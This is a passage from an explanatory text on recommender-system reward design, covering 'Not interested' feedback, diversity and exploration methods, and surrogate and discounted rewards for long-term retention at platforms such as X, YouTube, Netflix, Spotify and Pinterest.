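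*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender* reports a very different result from a later test. Automated accounts watched many videos on one topic, then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing about 88% of the topic's homepage recommendations on average, though the researchers found little effect on the recommendations beside videos. The two studies may be compatible. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and did little else, while Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube and may have kept watching videos similar to those they rejected.

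In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on TikTok. They trained automated accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts so that they could compare different reactions to videos from the same starting point. In an initial test on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of what accounts received if they kept watching them, 16% if they skipped them, and 4.75% if they marked them "Not interested", which was close to the level for an account with no history. The accounts that marked videos "Not interested" had watched each one first, so the negative feedback outweighed the watch time.

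In ten of 15 further runs across the three topics, the button reduced recommendations on the topic more than skipping did. In the other five, it did no better than skipping, which also reduced them considerably. Some of the accounts then went back to watching the topic. The topic returned in eleven of the 15 runs for accounts that had skipped, and in five for those that had used the button.

One of the researchers, Piotr Sapiezynski, told Northeastern Global News (*Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?*, 2026) that a button that doesn't work as promised is a deceptive design that violates the EU's Digital Services Act. TikTok had not commented when the article appeared. The relapses only weakly support that charge, because the accounts had stopped complaining and were watching every video they could identify on the topic, and a person who did that might well have changed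 their mind. Still, a feed that brings betting videos back so quickly after one lapse is a real problem for someone trying to give up betting.

### Campaigns, unpopular speech and silence

Even with the 468 claim corrected, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that coordinated reports could still affect the model's training or X's moderation. If hundreds of accounts report one author's posts, those reports can enter the training data, and the model may then predict a higher chance of reports from other viewers. Before any penalty, post A leads post B by 0.033, so adding about 1 in 7,000 to A's predicted report probability would erase the lead. A campaign of blocks would have to add about 1 in 900 to A's predicted block probability.

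When Twitter published its weights in 2023, Narayanan warned in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people might use such information to suppress others, though he also thought platforms could detect gaming. Personalised predictions offer some protection, because the model may learn only that accounts like the campaigners' report such posts. X's code doesn't show how well this works. A platform could also discount reports from accounts that act together, but it might then discount reports from real victims of a scam who happen to report it at the same time.

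Penalising reports can suppress legitimate speech even without a reporting campaign. Suppose a post argues for closing a town centre to cars, and the model predicts that a typical resident has a 10% chance of liking it and a 0.05% chance of reporting it. With the December weights, the like adds 0.071 to the score and the report subtracts 0.117, so on these two terms alone the post ranks at the bottom, although the resident is 200 times as likely to like it as to report it. Committed supporters may still see the post, because the model expects no reports from them, but it doesn't reach undecided residents. Asking for a reason, as TikTok's survey does, helps to distinguish abuse from disagreement if people answer honestly.

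The opposite error affects people who rarely complain. If one group dislikes a kind of post as much as another but presses "not interested" a tenth as often, an accurate model predicts a tenth of the complaints and applies a tenth of the penalty. The group that complains less therefore sees more of these posts. Platform staff can also exploit the gap between dislike and complaints. Moving the button one menu deeper would lower the complaint rate without improving the recommendations, and a team that measures harm by complaints would count this as a success.

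Some items hold attention without provoking any complaint. Chang and colleagues note that a long watch can reflect passive consumption as well as enjoyment. Narayanan praised Twitter's 2023 formula for leaving out predictions of whether a user would pause on a post, because rewarding pauses favours trashy content that people "can't help rubbernecking". X now rewards viewing time. At the August weight of 0.004 per second, a predicted 30 seconds spent viewing a car crash adds 0.12, as much as a 24% chance of a like, and if nobody objects, no penalty offsets it. Raising the penalties would help such posts, because it would push down the provocative posts that compete with them. Satisfaction surveys can catch some of these posts because they reach viewers who would never have complained, but viewers usually receive them soon after the video, when they may not yet regret the time.

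## Adding diversity and exploration terms

The rewards described so far score each item separately. A fifth video about the same football match may score as highly as the first and draw no complaints, but five of them make a poor feed. Designers therefore add diversity terms, which favour items unlike the others in the list, and exploration terms, which favour items the recommender has little data on.

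### How a feed narrows

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a closed feedback loop in recommenders that always show whatever they predict the user will like most. Users can respond only to what they see, and the recommender trains on those responses, so its recommendations move further towards what the user has already picked.

Suppose someone enjoys football and cooking equally and likes one video in ten on either subject. The recommender tries ten of each, and by chance the user likes two of the football videos and none of the cooking ones. It now estimates a 20% chance of a like for football and 0% for cooking, so it shows only football. After another 200 football videos, that estimate has fallen to about 10%, which is correct. The estimate for cooking is still zero, because the user never sees another cooking video. The loop corrects overestimates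 but leaves underestimates alone. (The user's own tastes may also shift towards football, which would hide the original mistake.)

### One user's variety and everyone's

A narrow feed for one user is a different problem from the concentration of a whole audience on a few items. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, illustrate this with four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume A and B, each user consumes two items instead of one, but nobody consumes C or D any more. Conversely, one person can listen only to true crime and another only to comedy while the audience as a whole listens to every genre.

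Holtz and colleagues found this second pattern on Spotify in 2019. They studied 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast. Some received ten podcast recommendations that a model chose from their music history, and the others received the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who streamed anything, the variety of categories per listener was 11.5% lower with personalisation, while variety across listeners was 6.0% higher. The 11.5% figure is unreliable because personalisation attracted people who would otherwise have streamed nothing, and they averaged only about 1.5 streams each, which leaves little room for variety. Holtz and colleagues say that this comparison isn't causal.

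*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm histories. The study tested eight recommendation methods, retrained monthly, and varied how often simulated users accepted a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. At the end, users who relied more on recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly across items. But within every simulation, each person's variety fell over time, which comparing heavy and light users of recommendations at a single moment would not show. Some of the apparent gains also involved little discovery. With one method on Last.fm, users spread their plays more evenly among artists they already listened to and found almost no new ones.

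The recommender can't be the whole cause of that decline, because variety fell at every level of reliance on it, including zero. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from their own past choices and another 40% from current bestsellers, so the simulation had some narrowing built in.

Across users, the results depended on the method and the market. On Amazon, one method raised the concentration of purchases from 0.71 with no recommendations to 0.95 with full reliance on them, where 0 means all products sell equally and 1 means one product accounts for all sales. On Last.fm, concentration changed little.

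Improvements to Netflix's recommender, by contrast, made real users' viewing less concentrated. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. A holdout group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while everyone else received each improvement as Netflix released it. The researchers, all Netflix employees, measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each title's squared share. The index is 0.5 if two titles have half the plays each, and 0.1 if ten titles have a tenth each. The improvements lowered the index by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays, and viewing hours rose by 0.37%.

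Those improvements were routine changes, such as better model designs and new weights on user actions, and none was meant to increase variety. Aridor and colleagues explain the result by arguing that recommenders tend to default to hits when they have too little data. A better model can find the audience for a moderately popular title from the same data, so it defaults to hits less often. The top 5% of titles lost share to the rest of the top half, but the bottom half barely gained, probably because those titles still produce too little data.

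Subscribers also played 1.2% more distinct titles, but their tastes could still have narrowed, because ten thrillers count as ten titles. The share of plays that lasted at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that earned a thumbs-up, perhaps because people tried extra titles that they cared less about.

### Choosing a varied list

Better predictions don't stop a ranker from filling one person's screen with near-copies. The oldest of the standard remedies comes from document search. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed maximal marginal relevance, which builds a list one item at a time. If S is the set of items already chosen, the next item is the one with the highest value of

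λ · relevance(i) − (1 − λ) · max similarity(i, j) over all j in S

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts against novelty.

Suppose item A scores 0.90, B scores 0.85 and C scores 0.60. A's similarity is 0.95 to B and 0.10 to C. A ranks first. With λ = 0.7, B's adjusted score is then 0.595 − 0.285 = 0.31 and C's is 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39, so C ranks second. If λ rises above about 0.77, B ranks second instead.

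Determinantal point processes judge the set as a whole. They are probability models under which similar items rarely appear together. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, build a table of numbers with the entries

L_ij = q_i · q_j · s_ij

where q is an item's quality score and s_ij is the similarity of items i and j, with s_ii = 1. The value of a set is the determinant of its part of the table. For two items, that is

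q_i² · q_j² · (1 − s_ij²)

Each item can be pictured as an arrow whose length is its quality, with similar items pointing in similar directions. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram spanned by two arrows, or the squared volume for a larger set, so it shrinks towards zero as the arrows line up.

| Pair | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90² × 0.85² × (1 − 0.95²) | 0.057 |
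| A and C | 0.90² × 0.60² × (1 − 0.10²) | 0.289 |

C, the weaker but different item, wins again, this time by a factor of five. But the penalty is mild for moderate similarity, and B would have won if its similarity to A had been below about 0.71.

A system can draw sets at random in proportion to these values, so that A and C appear about five times as often as A and B, or it can always look for the set with the highest value. Checking every set would take far too long, so *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (2017) builds the set one item at a time and speeds up the calculation. Its method can also apply the penalty only within a sliding window, so that a second football video can appear once the first is, say, ten places back.

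X applies a determinantal step to roughly its top 150 posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the setting that balances variety (0) against score (1) was 0.65 in August 2026. X then sorts the selected posts by their original scores, so the step affects which posts are selected but not their order. Two similar posts can still appear next to each other if both are selected.

A third method, calibration, aims for a list that matches the user's range of interests. If p(g) is the share of genre g in the user's history and q(g) is its share of the list, the penalty is

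Σ p(g) · log( p(g) / q(g) )

and the designer subtracts some multiple of it from the list's total score. Take a user whose history is 70% drama and 30% comedy. If each drama scores slightly higher than each comedy, sorting by score gives ten dramas. With nine dramas and one comedy the penalty is 0.154, with eight and two it is 0.028, and with seven and three it is zero. (For ten dramas it is infinite, so designers add a small amount to every genre's share.) Calibration protects minority interests, but only those already in the history. If the feedback loop has removed cooking from someone's history, calibration will keep it out.

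X also discounts repeated authors. The multiplier for an author's post with k higher-scoring posts by the same author in the feed is

0.75 × 0.5ᵏ + 0.25

which gives 1, 0.625, 0.4375 and 0.34 for the first four posts and never falls below 0.25. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists the same first three values for Twitter's older code. If an author has three posts that score 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, the discount reduces the second to 0.119 and the third to 0.079, and a stranger's post at 0.13 moves ahead of both. The discount takes no account of content. It penalises an author who writes about three different subjects and does nothing about ten authors who repeat the same joke, so X needs the determinantal step as well.

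All these methods require someone to decide how much variety is worth. *CAViaR* (2023) estimates this from behaviour instead. Its model predicts how much a lack of variety will reduce a user's engagement with each video and adjusts the score accordingly. In a live test on Facebook Watch, engagement rose by 1.7% and daily users by 1.5%. This approach adds variety only to the extent that it is predicted to increase engagement, so it has the weaknesses of engagement as a proxy.

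### Exploration bonuses

A varied list can still contain only items the recommender is sure about. To fix the cooking example, the recommender has to choose some videos because it is unsure about them.

One way is to add a bonus for uncertainty and rank by

m + c · √v

where m is the predicted response, v is the variance of that prediction and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a familiar video has a prediction of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a new one has 0.45 with 0.10. With c = 1, the new video wins by 0.55 to 0.52. If viewers then ignore it, its prediction and its uncertainty both fall, and it drops out.

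Su and colleagues use a random version, called Thompson sampling, on a Google short-video service with billions of users. The ranker draws each video's score from a bell curve with mean m and variance v, then sorts by the draws. In the example, the new video would come out ahead about 31% of the time. To find the variance, they describe each pairing of a user and a video by φ, a list of 128 numbers from the last layer of the ranker's neural network, and calculate

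v = σ² · φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

Here σ² is a noise constant, and Σ is a matrix that accumulates φφᵀ over all past training examples. The more examples the model has trained on that resemble the new pairing, the smaller v becomes. In a six-week test, the change raised positive responses to recent videos by 1% to 3%, depending on the videos' age, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The daily number of satisfied users, as estimated by a model trained on surveys, also rose.

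Su and colleagues tested exploration by reserving recommendation slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had collected a set number of positive responses, it had to compete for slots normally. A test that divides only the users can't measure the benefit, because both groups share one catalogue and a video discovered by one group becomes available to the other. They therefore divided the videos between the groups too. Over three months, the group with exploration had about 50% more videos that collected at least 10,000 positive responses, and the increase was similar for videos that collected ten million.

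The evidence that users benefit from this larger pool is indirect. Hiding random parts of the catalogue from some users for four weeks reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and the drop grew over time. But random hiding also removes established favourites, so the benefit of adding obscure videos may be smaller than this drop.

Exploration can reduce short-term engagement only slightly. *Online Matching* (2023), another Google system, explored roughly ten million fresh videos and lost 0.05% of overall engagement. At the Chinese retailer JD, *DEGR* (2026) raised the main click measure over seven days by 1.22% with a constraint on the diversity of its exploration and by 0.72% without it. X can give small accounts a modest boost by moving one post up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has fewer than 1,000 impressions.

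Exploration models can also be limited by the feedback loop they are meant to break. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes earlier models that learn to suggest new interests from users' past moves between interests. If the feed has never led anyone from chess to pottery, such a model has no examples of that move. The paper instead uses Google's Gemini language model to propose a new interest based on two of the user's past ones. In live tests, this method's recommendations were more novel and of better quality than those of the existing models.

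### Whether variety costs engagement

Recommending similar videos can keep people watching longer in the short run. In *WATCHLENS*, Kim and Lee (2026) had thirty students use a short-video app for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The home feed always mixed five categories. The recommendations beside each video came from that video's category on two of the days and from all five categories on the other two. Half the students got the similar recommendations first.

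| Median per student | Similar videos | Mixed videos |
|---|---|---|
| Time watched per session | 1,078.5 seconds | 700.2 seconds |
| Time on each video's page | 44.8 seconds | 34.0 seconds |
| Videos per session | 25 | 23 |

A team that rewarded session length would choose similar recommendations. But when students stopped watching mixed recommendations, they usually returned to the home feed rather than leaving the app. They returned to the feed after 30.7% of videos, compared with 24.6% for similar recommendations, while the rates of leaving were close, at 3.0% and 2.5%. Students also had to use the app for 20 minutes a day, so longer sessions may partly reflect fewer sessions. The figures don't show which version students preferred, and four days is too short for boredom to set in.

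Variety has done better in larger and longer tests. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, report substantial short-term and long-term increases in engagement on YouTube's homepage. Their model used examples of users' preferences to learn how much similarity people would tolerate. Together with the Facebook Watch result, this suggests that a sorted list is often too repetitive, even if engagement is the only goal.

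Besbes used a theoretical model in 2024 to study how much users value variety. In the model, an app shows two items at a time, and the user picks one or leaves. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users and −1 to everyone else. If both items are popular, the user picks something 84% of the time. If one is niche, a user who isn't a fan picks something only 76% of the time, so an app that optimizes only for today's engagement never shows niche items.

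The alternative policy shows one of each until the user's choices make them seem less likely to be a fan than they did at the start, then switches to popular items. If the app optimizes only for the present visit, this policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises the value to users by 29.3%. With a discount factor of 0.99, so that later visits count almost as much as this one, it lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises the value to users by 53.4%. The engagement loss shrinks because the app soon identifies most users who aren't fans, while the fans continue to benefit.

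The small loss in this result is more convincing than the large gain, which depends on the assumption that the rarer the fans are, the more they love niche items. Under this assumption, if 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them, which adds almost 1 to the average value per visit, compared with 1.86 from popular items alone. If it were worth 9 to each fan, the gain would be less than 5%. Real audiences may include a few such devoted fans, but we can't determine how many from the model.

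### Fake variety and unwanted variety

An author can escape X's discount by posting from several accounts. Suppose two posts would each score 0.12 before the discount with a viewer who follows the author. If both come from the same account, the second falls to 0.075. If the second comes from another account that the viewer doesn't follow, only the 0.75 multiplier for unfollowed accounts applies, and it scores 0.09. A fourth post would score 0.041 from the original account, but 0.09 from a separate unfollowed one. The extra accounts may also have few enough followers to qualify for X's exploration slot. However, the ranker may predict less engagement for an account with no track record, and the determinantal step can catch near-copies. The incentive can be inferred from the formula, but the number of people who act on it can't. A platform could apply one discount to all accounts with the same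 owner, though that would also penalize a newspaper that runs separate accounts for sport and politics.

Creators can also make a duplicate video look different. Suppose the creator of item B mirrors the picture and rewrites the title, and its measured similarity to A falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The value of A and B together rises from 0.057 to 0.375, which is more than the value of A and C, although the viewer still gets the same video twice. How easy this is depends on what the similarity measure compares. Ibrahim and colleagues compare only titles and descriptions, so a new description could be enough on their system.

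Their live test shows how much two measures of variety can differ. It ran for ten days with about 400,000 users of pass Culture, a French government app that gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on books, cinema, theatre and other culture. The app is meant to broaden their tastes. In the table below, volume is the square root of the determinant without the quality scores. The novelty score awards up to 6.5 points for categories, venues and genres that the user hasn't tried.

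| | Click rate | Volume, relative to the existing system | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.54% | 1 | 3.13 |
| Determinantal, with personal quality scores | 0.34% | 12 | 3.51 |
| Determinantal, with equal quality scores | 0.29% | 15.8 | 3.59 |

With personal quality scores, volume rose twelvefold but novelty rose by only 12%. Two manga with very different plots can have very different descriptions, which increases volume, but the second gives a manga reader no new category. A team that reported only volume would be claiming a large change that its users could hardly notice.

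Clicks fell by 37%. A programme that wants to interest manga readers in opera may accept some loss, but the test did not measure whether users went to the opera. The version that ignored users' preferences did best on both measures of variety and worst on clicks, so a team with a target for variety alone would have released it. Ibrahim and colleagues plan to give quality more weight.

Wilhelm and colleagues warn that a diversity model can make a feed seem worse if its measure of variety doesn't match the user's perception. Someone comparing bicycles before buying one wants ten similar reviews, and someone who has just marked betting videos "not interested" doesn't want to see more of them because the recommender's estimate of their interest is uncertain. Filters for explicit refusals should therefore override any exploration bonus. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested letting people set λ themselves,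 starting low to survey a subject and raising it to concentrate on one part. Few people may use such a control, but those who do would show the platform how much variety they want, which it can't reliably infer from clicks.

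## Building rewards for retention and other long-term outcomes

The benefits of a more varied feed can take months to appear, and a reward computed from today's clicks misses them. Retention (whether a user comes back to the service or keeps subscribing) is closer to what platforms want. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that platforms put long-term business results first but can't run ordinary experiments long enough to observe them.

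### Why retention is a poor direct reward

Changes in retention are rare and slow to appear. At Google, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, 2022) followed two million occasional users of a platform that serves billions. Only 2.3% had become frequent visitors five months later. Among users who became frequent visitors within ten months, the median time to do so was 14 weeks.

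Retention also depends on factors other than the feed. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo et al., 2023) reports that retention at Kuaishou varies with social events and between weekdays and weekends, and that heavy users tend to return anyway.

The hardest problem is credit assignment, or working out which videos caused a viewer to return. Kuaishou sends six videos per request, so a session of 20 requests contains 120 videos but is followed by only one return visit. Suppose one excellent video raises the chance that a viewer comes back tomorrow from 80% to 80.1%. To detect that reliably, a platform would have to show the video to about 2.5 million randomly chosen people, an audience few videos ever get, and withhold it from as many others.

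Netflix has the same difficulty. Its ultimate goal is still retention, but *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that optimising for retention alone is impractical.

### Surrogates at Google and Netflix

A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a delayed outcome, as cholesterol does for heart disease. Wang and colleagues looked for surrogates in 20 weeks of logs. They divided the logs into two-week periods and measured each occasional user's behavior in each period, such as how many topics they covered, how often they went back to the same item and how soon they returned to the homepage. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict from the first four weeks who would be a frequent visitor at the end. When given a pair of users, only one of whom became a frequent visitor,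 the model correctly identified that user 69% of the time.

Active users might score well on every measure, so the researchers repeated the analysis among people who had consumed similar numbers of items in the first two weeks. Accuracy fell to between 57% and 63%, but consuming a wide range of topics and returning quickly to the homepage were repeatedly among the best predictors.

They measured the spread of topics by its entropy, D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is topic i's share of what the user consumed over two weeks. The new reward is

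R = R₀ · exp[5 · (D_after − D_before)]

where R₀ is the old reward, and D_after and D_before include and exclude the item just consumed. Suppose someone has watched eight football videos and one cooking video. A second cooking video raises D from 0.349 to 0.500 and multiplies the reward by 2.1. Another football video lowers D to 0.325 and multiplies the reward by 0.89. A first gardening video would multiply it by 4.3, so the formula pays most for topics the user has never tried. An item that the user ignores still earns nothing, because its old reward is zero.

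The homepage version multiplies an item's reward by 11 if the user returns to the homepage within a set time and consumes something at length.

In live tests, the topic reward improved overall enjoyment and a proxy for visiting frequency, and the gains grew during testing. The homepage reward increased visits, mainly among people who had visited rarely. It also increased satisfied consumption. This is better evidence than the extra homepage visits, because the reward directly targeted those visits.

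Wang and colleagues argue that a behaviour is more likely to cause return visits if it predicts them well across many resampled groups of users. This argument is weak because people with free time may both explore more topics and visit more often, and that correlation would appear in every resampled group. The live tests are much better evidence for the two surrogates.

Netflix's proxy reward depends on what a member does with a recommended title, such as playing it, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up. Engineers develop the formula by trial and error, proposing a change, training a new policy on it and testing that policy on members. Some feedback arrives late, because a member may take weeks to finish a series, so another model predicts the missing feedback. Suppose a play counts 1, finishing counts 3 and a thumbs-up counts 2. If someone has just started a series and the model predicts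 a 40% chance of finishing and a 10% chance of a thumbs-up, the reward can be calculated immediately as 1 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 2.4.

Pan and colleagues often found that a model that did better on past data performed no better, or even worse, in live tests. They attribute this to gaps between the proxy and long-term satisfaction, which a better model can exploit more fully. In these cases, Netflix keeps the better model and revises the proxy.

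### How a surrogate fails once it becomes the target

Surrogates, like action weights fitted to retention, can reward a behaviour that correlates with return visits in past data but doesn't cause them. For example, a hypothetical platform might notice that people who watch videos on more topics are more likely to return, and so start to reward topic variety.

| | Topics a week, before | Topics a week, after | Return next month, before | Return next month, after |
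|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious half of users | 8 | 9 | 80% | 80% |
| Settled half of users | 2 | 5 | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone | 5 | 7 | 60% | 55% |

In the past data, retention is 6.7 percentage points higher for each extra topic a user watches. Two extra topics should therefore raise retention from 60% to about 73%, but under the new reward it falls to 55%. Curious users watched many topics because they had wide interests and time to spare, which is also why they came back. Settled users came for one or two subjects, and the new reward pushes those subjects down the feed.

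Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for streaming services, where people with more free time both watch more and renew more. A change might greatly increase viewing among members who were never going to cancel and slightly reduce it among those close to cancelling, so total viewing would rise while renewals fell.

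*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions under which a surrogate gives the right answer. The first is that, among people with the same surrogate score, those who received the new recommender have the same long-term outcomes as those who didn't. The second is that the score and the outcome have the same relationship in the new experiment as in the earlier data. The invented platform violates the first assumption because users it pushed to five topics return less often than people who chose five topics themselves.

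A platform can reduce the problem by learning from its past experiments instead of its users' habits. Each experiment changed something for a random group, so free time can explain a difference between groups only by chance. Chance still matters, because most experiments have very little effect. If one group happens to include more people with free time, both its viewing and its renewals will be high, and the coincidence will look like an effect in a regression across experiments.

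Bibaut and colleagues therefore split every group at random. In the simplest version, with two halves, the estimated effect of the surrogate on the outcome is

β = Σ S₁Y₂ / Σ S₁S₂

where the sums run over the groups, S₁ and S₂ are the surrogate's averages in the two halves, and Y₂ is the average outcome in the second half, all measured relative to the overall average. A lucky draw in one half doesn't carry over to the other, so it no longer creates a false link. Netflix has put work of this kind into practice. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company used 123 past tests to justify a new proxy metric, which it had since computed for 257 tests.

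The workshop's experts thought that a change rarely moves a surrogate and the long-term outcome in opposite directions. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts also found that elaborate surrogates often do no better than the short-run value of the long-term metric itself, such as the number of daily users in the first week.

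However, the known exceptions include changes to content quality, where proxy exploitation matters most. Facebook left some quality terms, including those against clickbait, out of the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months. A platform that relied on the 95% figure could therefore make the wrong decisions about clickbait even if most of its other decisions were right.

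People who leave can also distort the comparison. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026) warn that a change can look good at first and neutral later, yet reduce total value by driving users away. If 1,000 people watch for ten minutes a day under the old system and 900 do so under the new one, average viewing per remaining user is the same but total viewing is 10% lower.

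### Adding up discounted rewards

A recommender can maximise the sum of the rewards that follow each recommendation, discounted by a factor γ per day, instead of relying on one early sign of a long-term outcome. Suppose item A gives 10 minutes of viewing today, while item B gives 6 minutes today and leads to 6 more tomorrow. If the reward is minutes viewed, A is worth 10 and B is worth 6 + 6γ, so the recommender chooses B when γ is above 2/3.

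| | Today | Tomorrow | Total with γ = 0.5 | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Item B | 6 | 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 5.4 = 11.4 |

B overtakes A once γ exceeds two-thirds. Even a daily discount factor of 0.9 gives little weight to outcomes weeks away, because a minute of viewing 30 days from now counts as only 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, of a minute today.

YouTube was an early large-scale user of this approach. Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, adapted REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, to a catalogue of millions of videos. For each logged recommendation of item a to a user in state s, the method adjusts the policy π by

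[π(a | s) / β(a | s)] · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the discounted sum of rewards from that moment on, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of adjustment that makes the item more likely. The better the rewards that followed, the larger the adjustment. The fraction reweights records that other policies, written as β, produced, much as Jeunen and colleagues reweighted users to estimate the effect of new action weights. Wang and colleagues later tested their surrogates on a recommender of this kind.

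Since R includes everything that follows, a forgettable clip gets credit for the excellent video after it. Much of this luck averages out over many records, but credit for distant rewards remains noisy. Correcting for a whole session is harder because the fractions for successive choices multiply. If the new policy were 1.5 times as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, that session would count about 58 times, so a few unusual sessions could dominate training. Researchers are still developing such corrections, as in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026).

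Cai and colleagues made the return visit itself part of the reward at Kuaishou. Their policy doesn't choose videos directly. For each request, it sets weights between 0 and 4 on eight predictions, such as watch time, likes and comments, and the system shows the six videos with the highest scores. The policy learns to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time between the end of the first session and the start of the next, T₂ is the following gap, and so on. The discount factor is 0.95, and it applies between sessions but not within them. If it applied to every request, the first of 50 requests would get only 8% of the credit that the last one gets.

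To reduce noise, the researchers divide each user's actual return time by a predicted one, so a lower result is better. A user who was predicted to return in ten hours and returns in five scores 0.5. A user who was predicted to return in two hours and returns in four scores 2, which is worse even though they came back sooner. The researchers also train a separate policy for less active users so that heavy users don't dominate the training. Because returns arrive slowly, the policy also receives immediate rewards for watch time and interactions, so it still optimises partly for engagement.

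Kuaishou compared this policy with an automated search for good weights. After 100 days, people opened the app 0.45% more often under the policy, the number of daily users was 0.2% higher and next-day retention was 0.053% higher. The gains are small, but Cai and colleagues say that a 0.01% change in retention is statistically significant on short-video platforms. The gains rose sharply between days 80 and 100, so a two-week test would have missed much of the benefit.

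A policy can also exploit a reward based on return time. Someone who checks the app for two minutes every hour scores far better than someone who watches happily for an hour each evening. A policy could learn to end sessions on something unfinished, so that people come back to see the rest. Cai and colleagues don't report either problem, but the formula would reward both.

### Updating the forecast as listeners return

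Spotify forecasts a long-term outcome directly and revises the forecast as evidence comes in. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe its use for podcasts. When Spotify recommends a show that the user hasn't heard before, the score is

P(user tries the show) × expected active days

where active days are those on which the user plays the show during the 60 days after first trying it. Suppose 10% of people would try a comedy and then listen on 3 days, while 4% would try a history series and then listen on 12. The comedy scores 0.30 and the history series scores 0.48, so the history series ranks first.

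Spotify has to wait 60 days to observe a new show's active days. Its earlier system gave all new shows the same value in the meantime. The new method starts with a forecast based on older shows, including how their listening in the first days relates to listening later. Suppose new shows average 6 active days, and shows gain 2 more for every 10 percentage points more listeners who return in the first week. If a new show's return rate is 20 points above average, its forecast rises towards 10. If the show has few listeners so far, the high rate could be luck, so the forecast might rise only to 8. The forecast gives more weight to the show's own data as more listeners and days are observed.

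Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulations based on real listening records from 200 shows. A recommender that used only next-day returns to rate shows kept making poor choices however much data it collected. One that waited for the full 60 days did about as badly until the first results arrived. The updating method did almost as well as a hypothetical recommender given all 60 days of results immediately. But without what it had learnt from older shows, it did no better than the recommender that waited. The method therefore relies on new shows attracting listeners in roughly the same way as old ones.

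Spotify then ran a two-month live test involving hundreds of millions of users. It recommended about as many new shows as before, but different ones. Per recommendation, people tried new shows nearly 30% more often, and active days for those shows rose by over 50%. Across all shows, active days per recommendation rose by 7% while slightly fewer people tried something, so a team that counted only first plays would have rejected the change.

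These figures cover only listening that began with a recommendation on one part of the home page, so they don't show whether people listened more in total or kept their subscriptions. Counting active days also favours shows that publish often. A five-minute daily bulletin can accumulate up to 60 active days, while a weekly documentary that people play on the day of release can accumulate about 9, however much they value it.

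### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest combines surrogates with discounted sums. Its July 2026 paper, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, begins by looking for early signs that an occasional user will become a regular one. Among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks, about 4% were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

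People who see more items also click more, so the researchers measured each person's actions per item seen and compared that with the person's own recent rate. If someone usually clicks on 5 of 100 items and today clicks on 20 of 1,000, their clicks have quadrupled but their click rate has fallen from 5% to 2%. After this correction, clicks and light browsing across many categories were associated with a lower chance of becoming a regular user, although both had looked like good signs before. Saving items and exploring several categories in depth remained good signs.

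Pinterest turned these findings into three rewards. The reward for deeper sessions is the discounted sum of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation. If each action is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a download at the second step and a save at the fourth give a reward of 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629.

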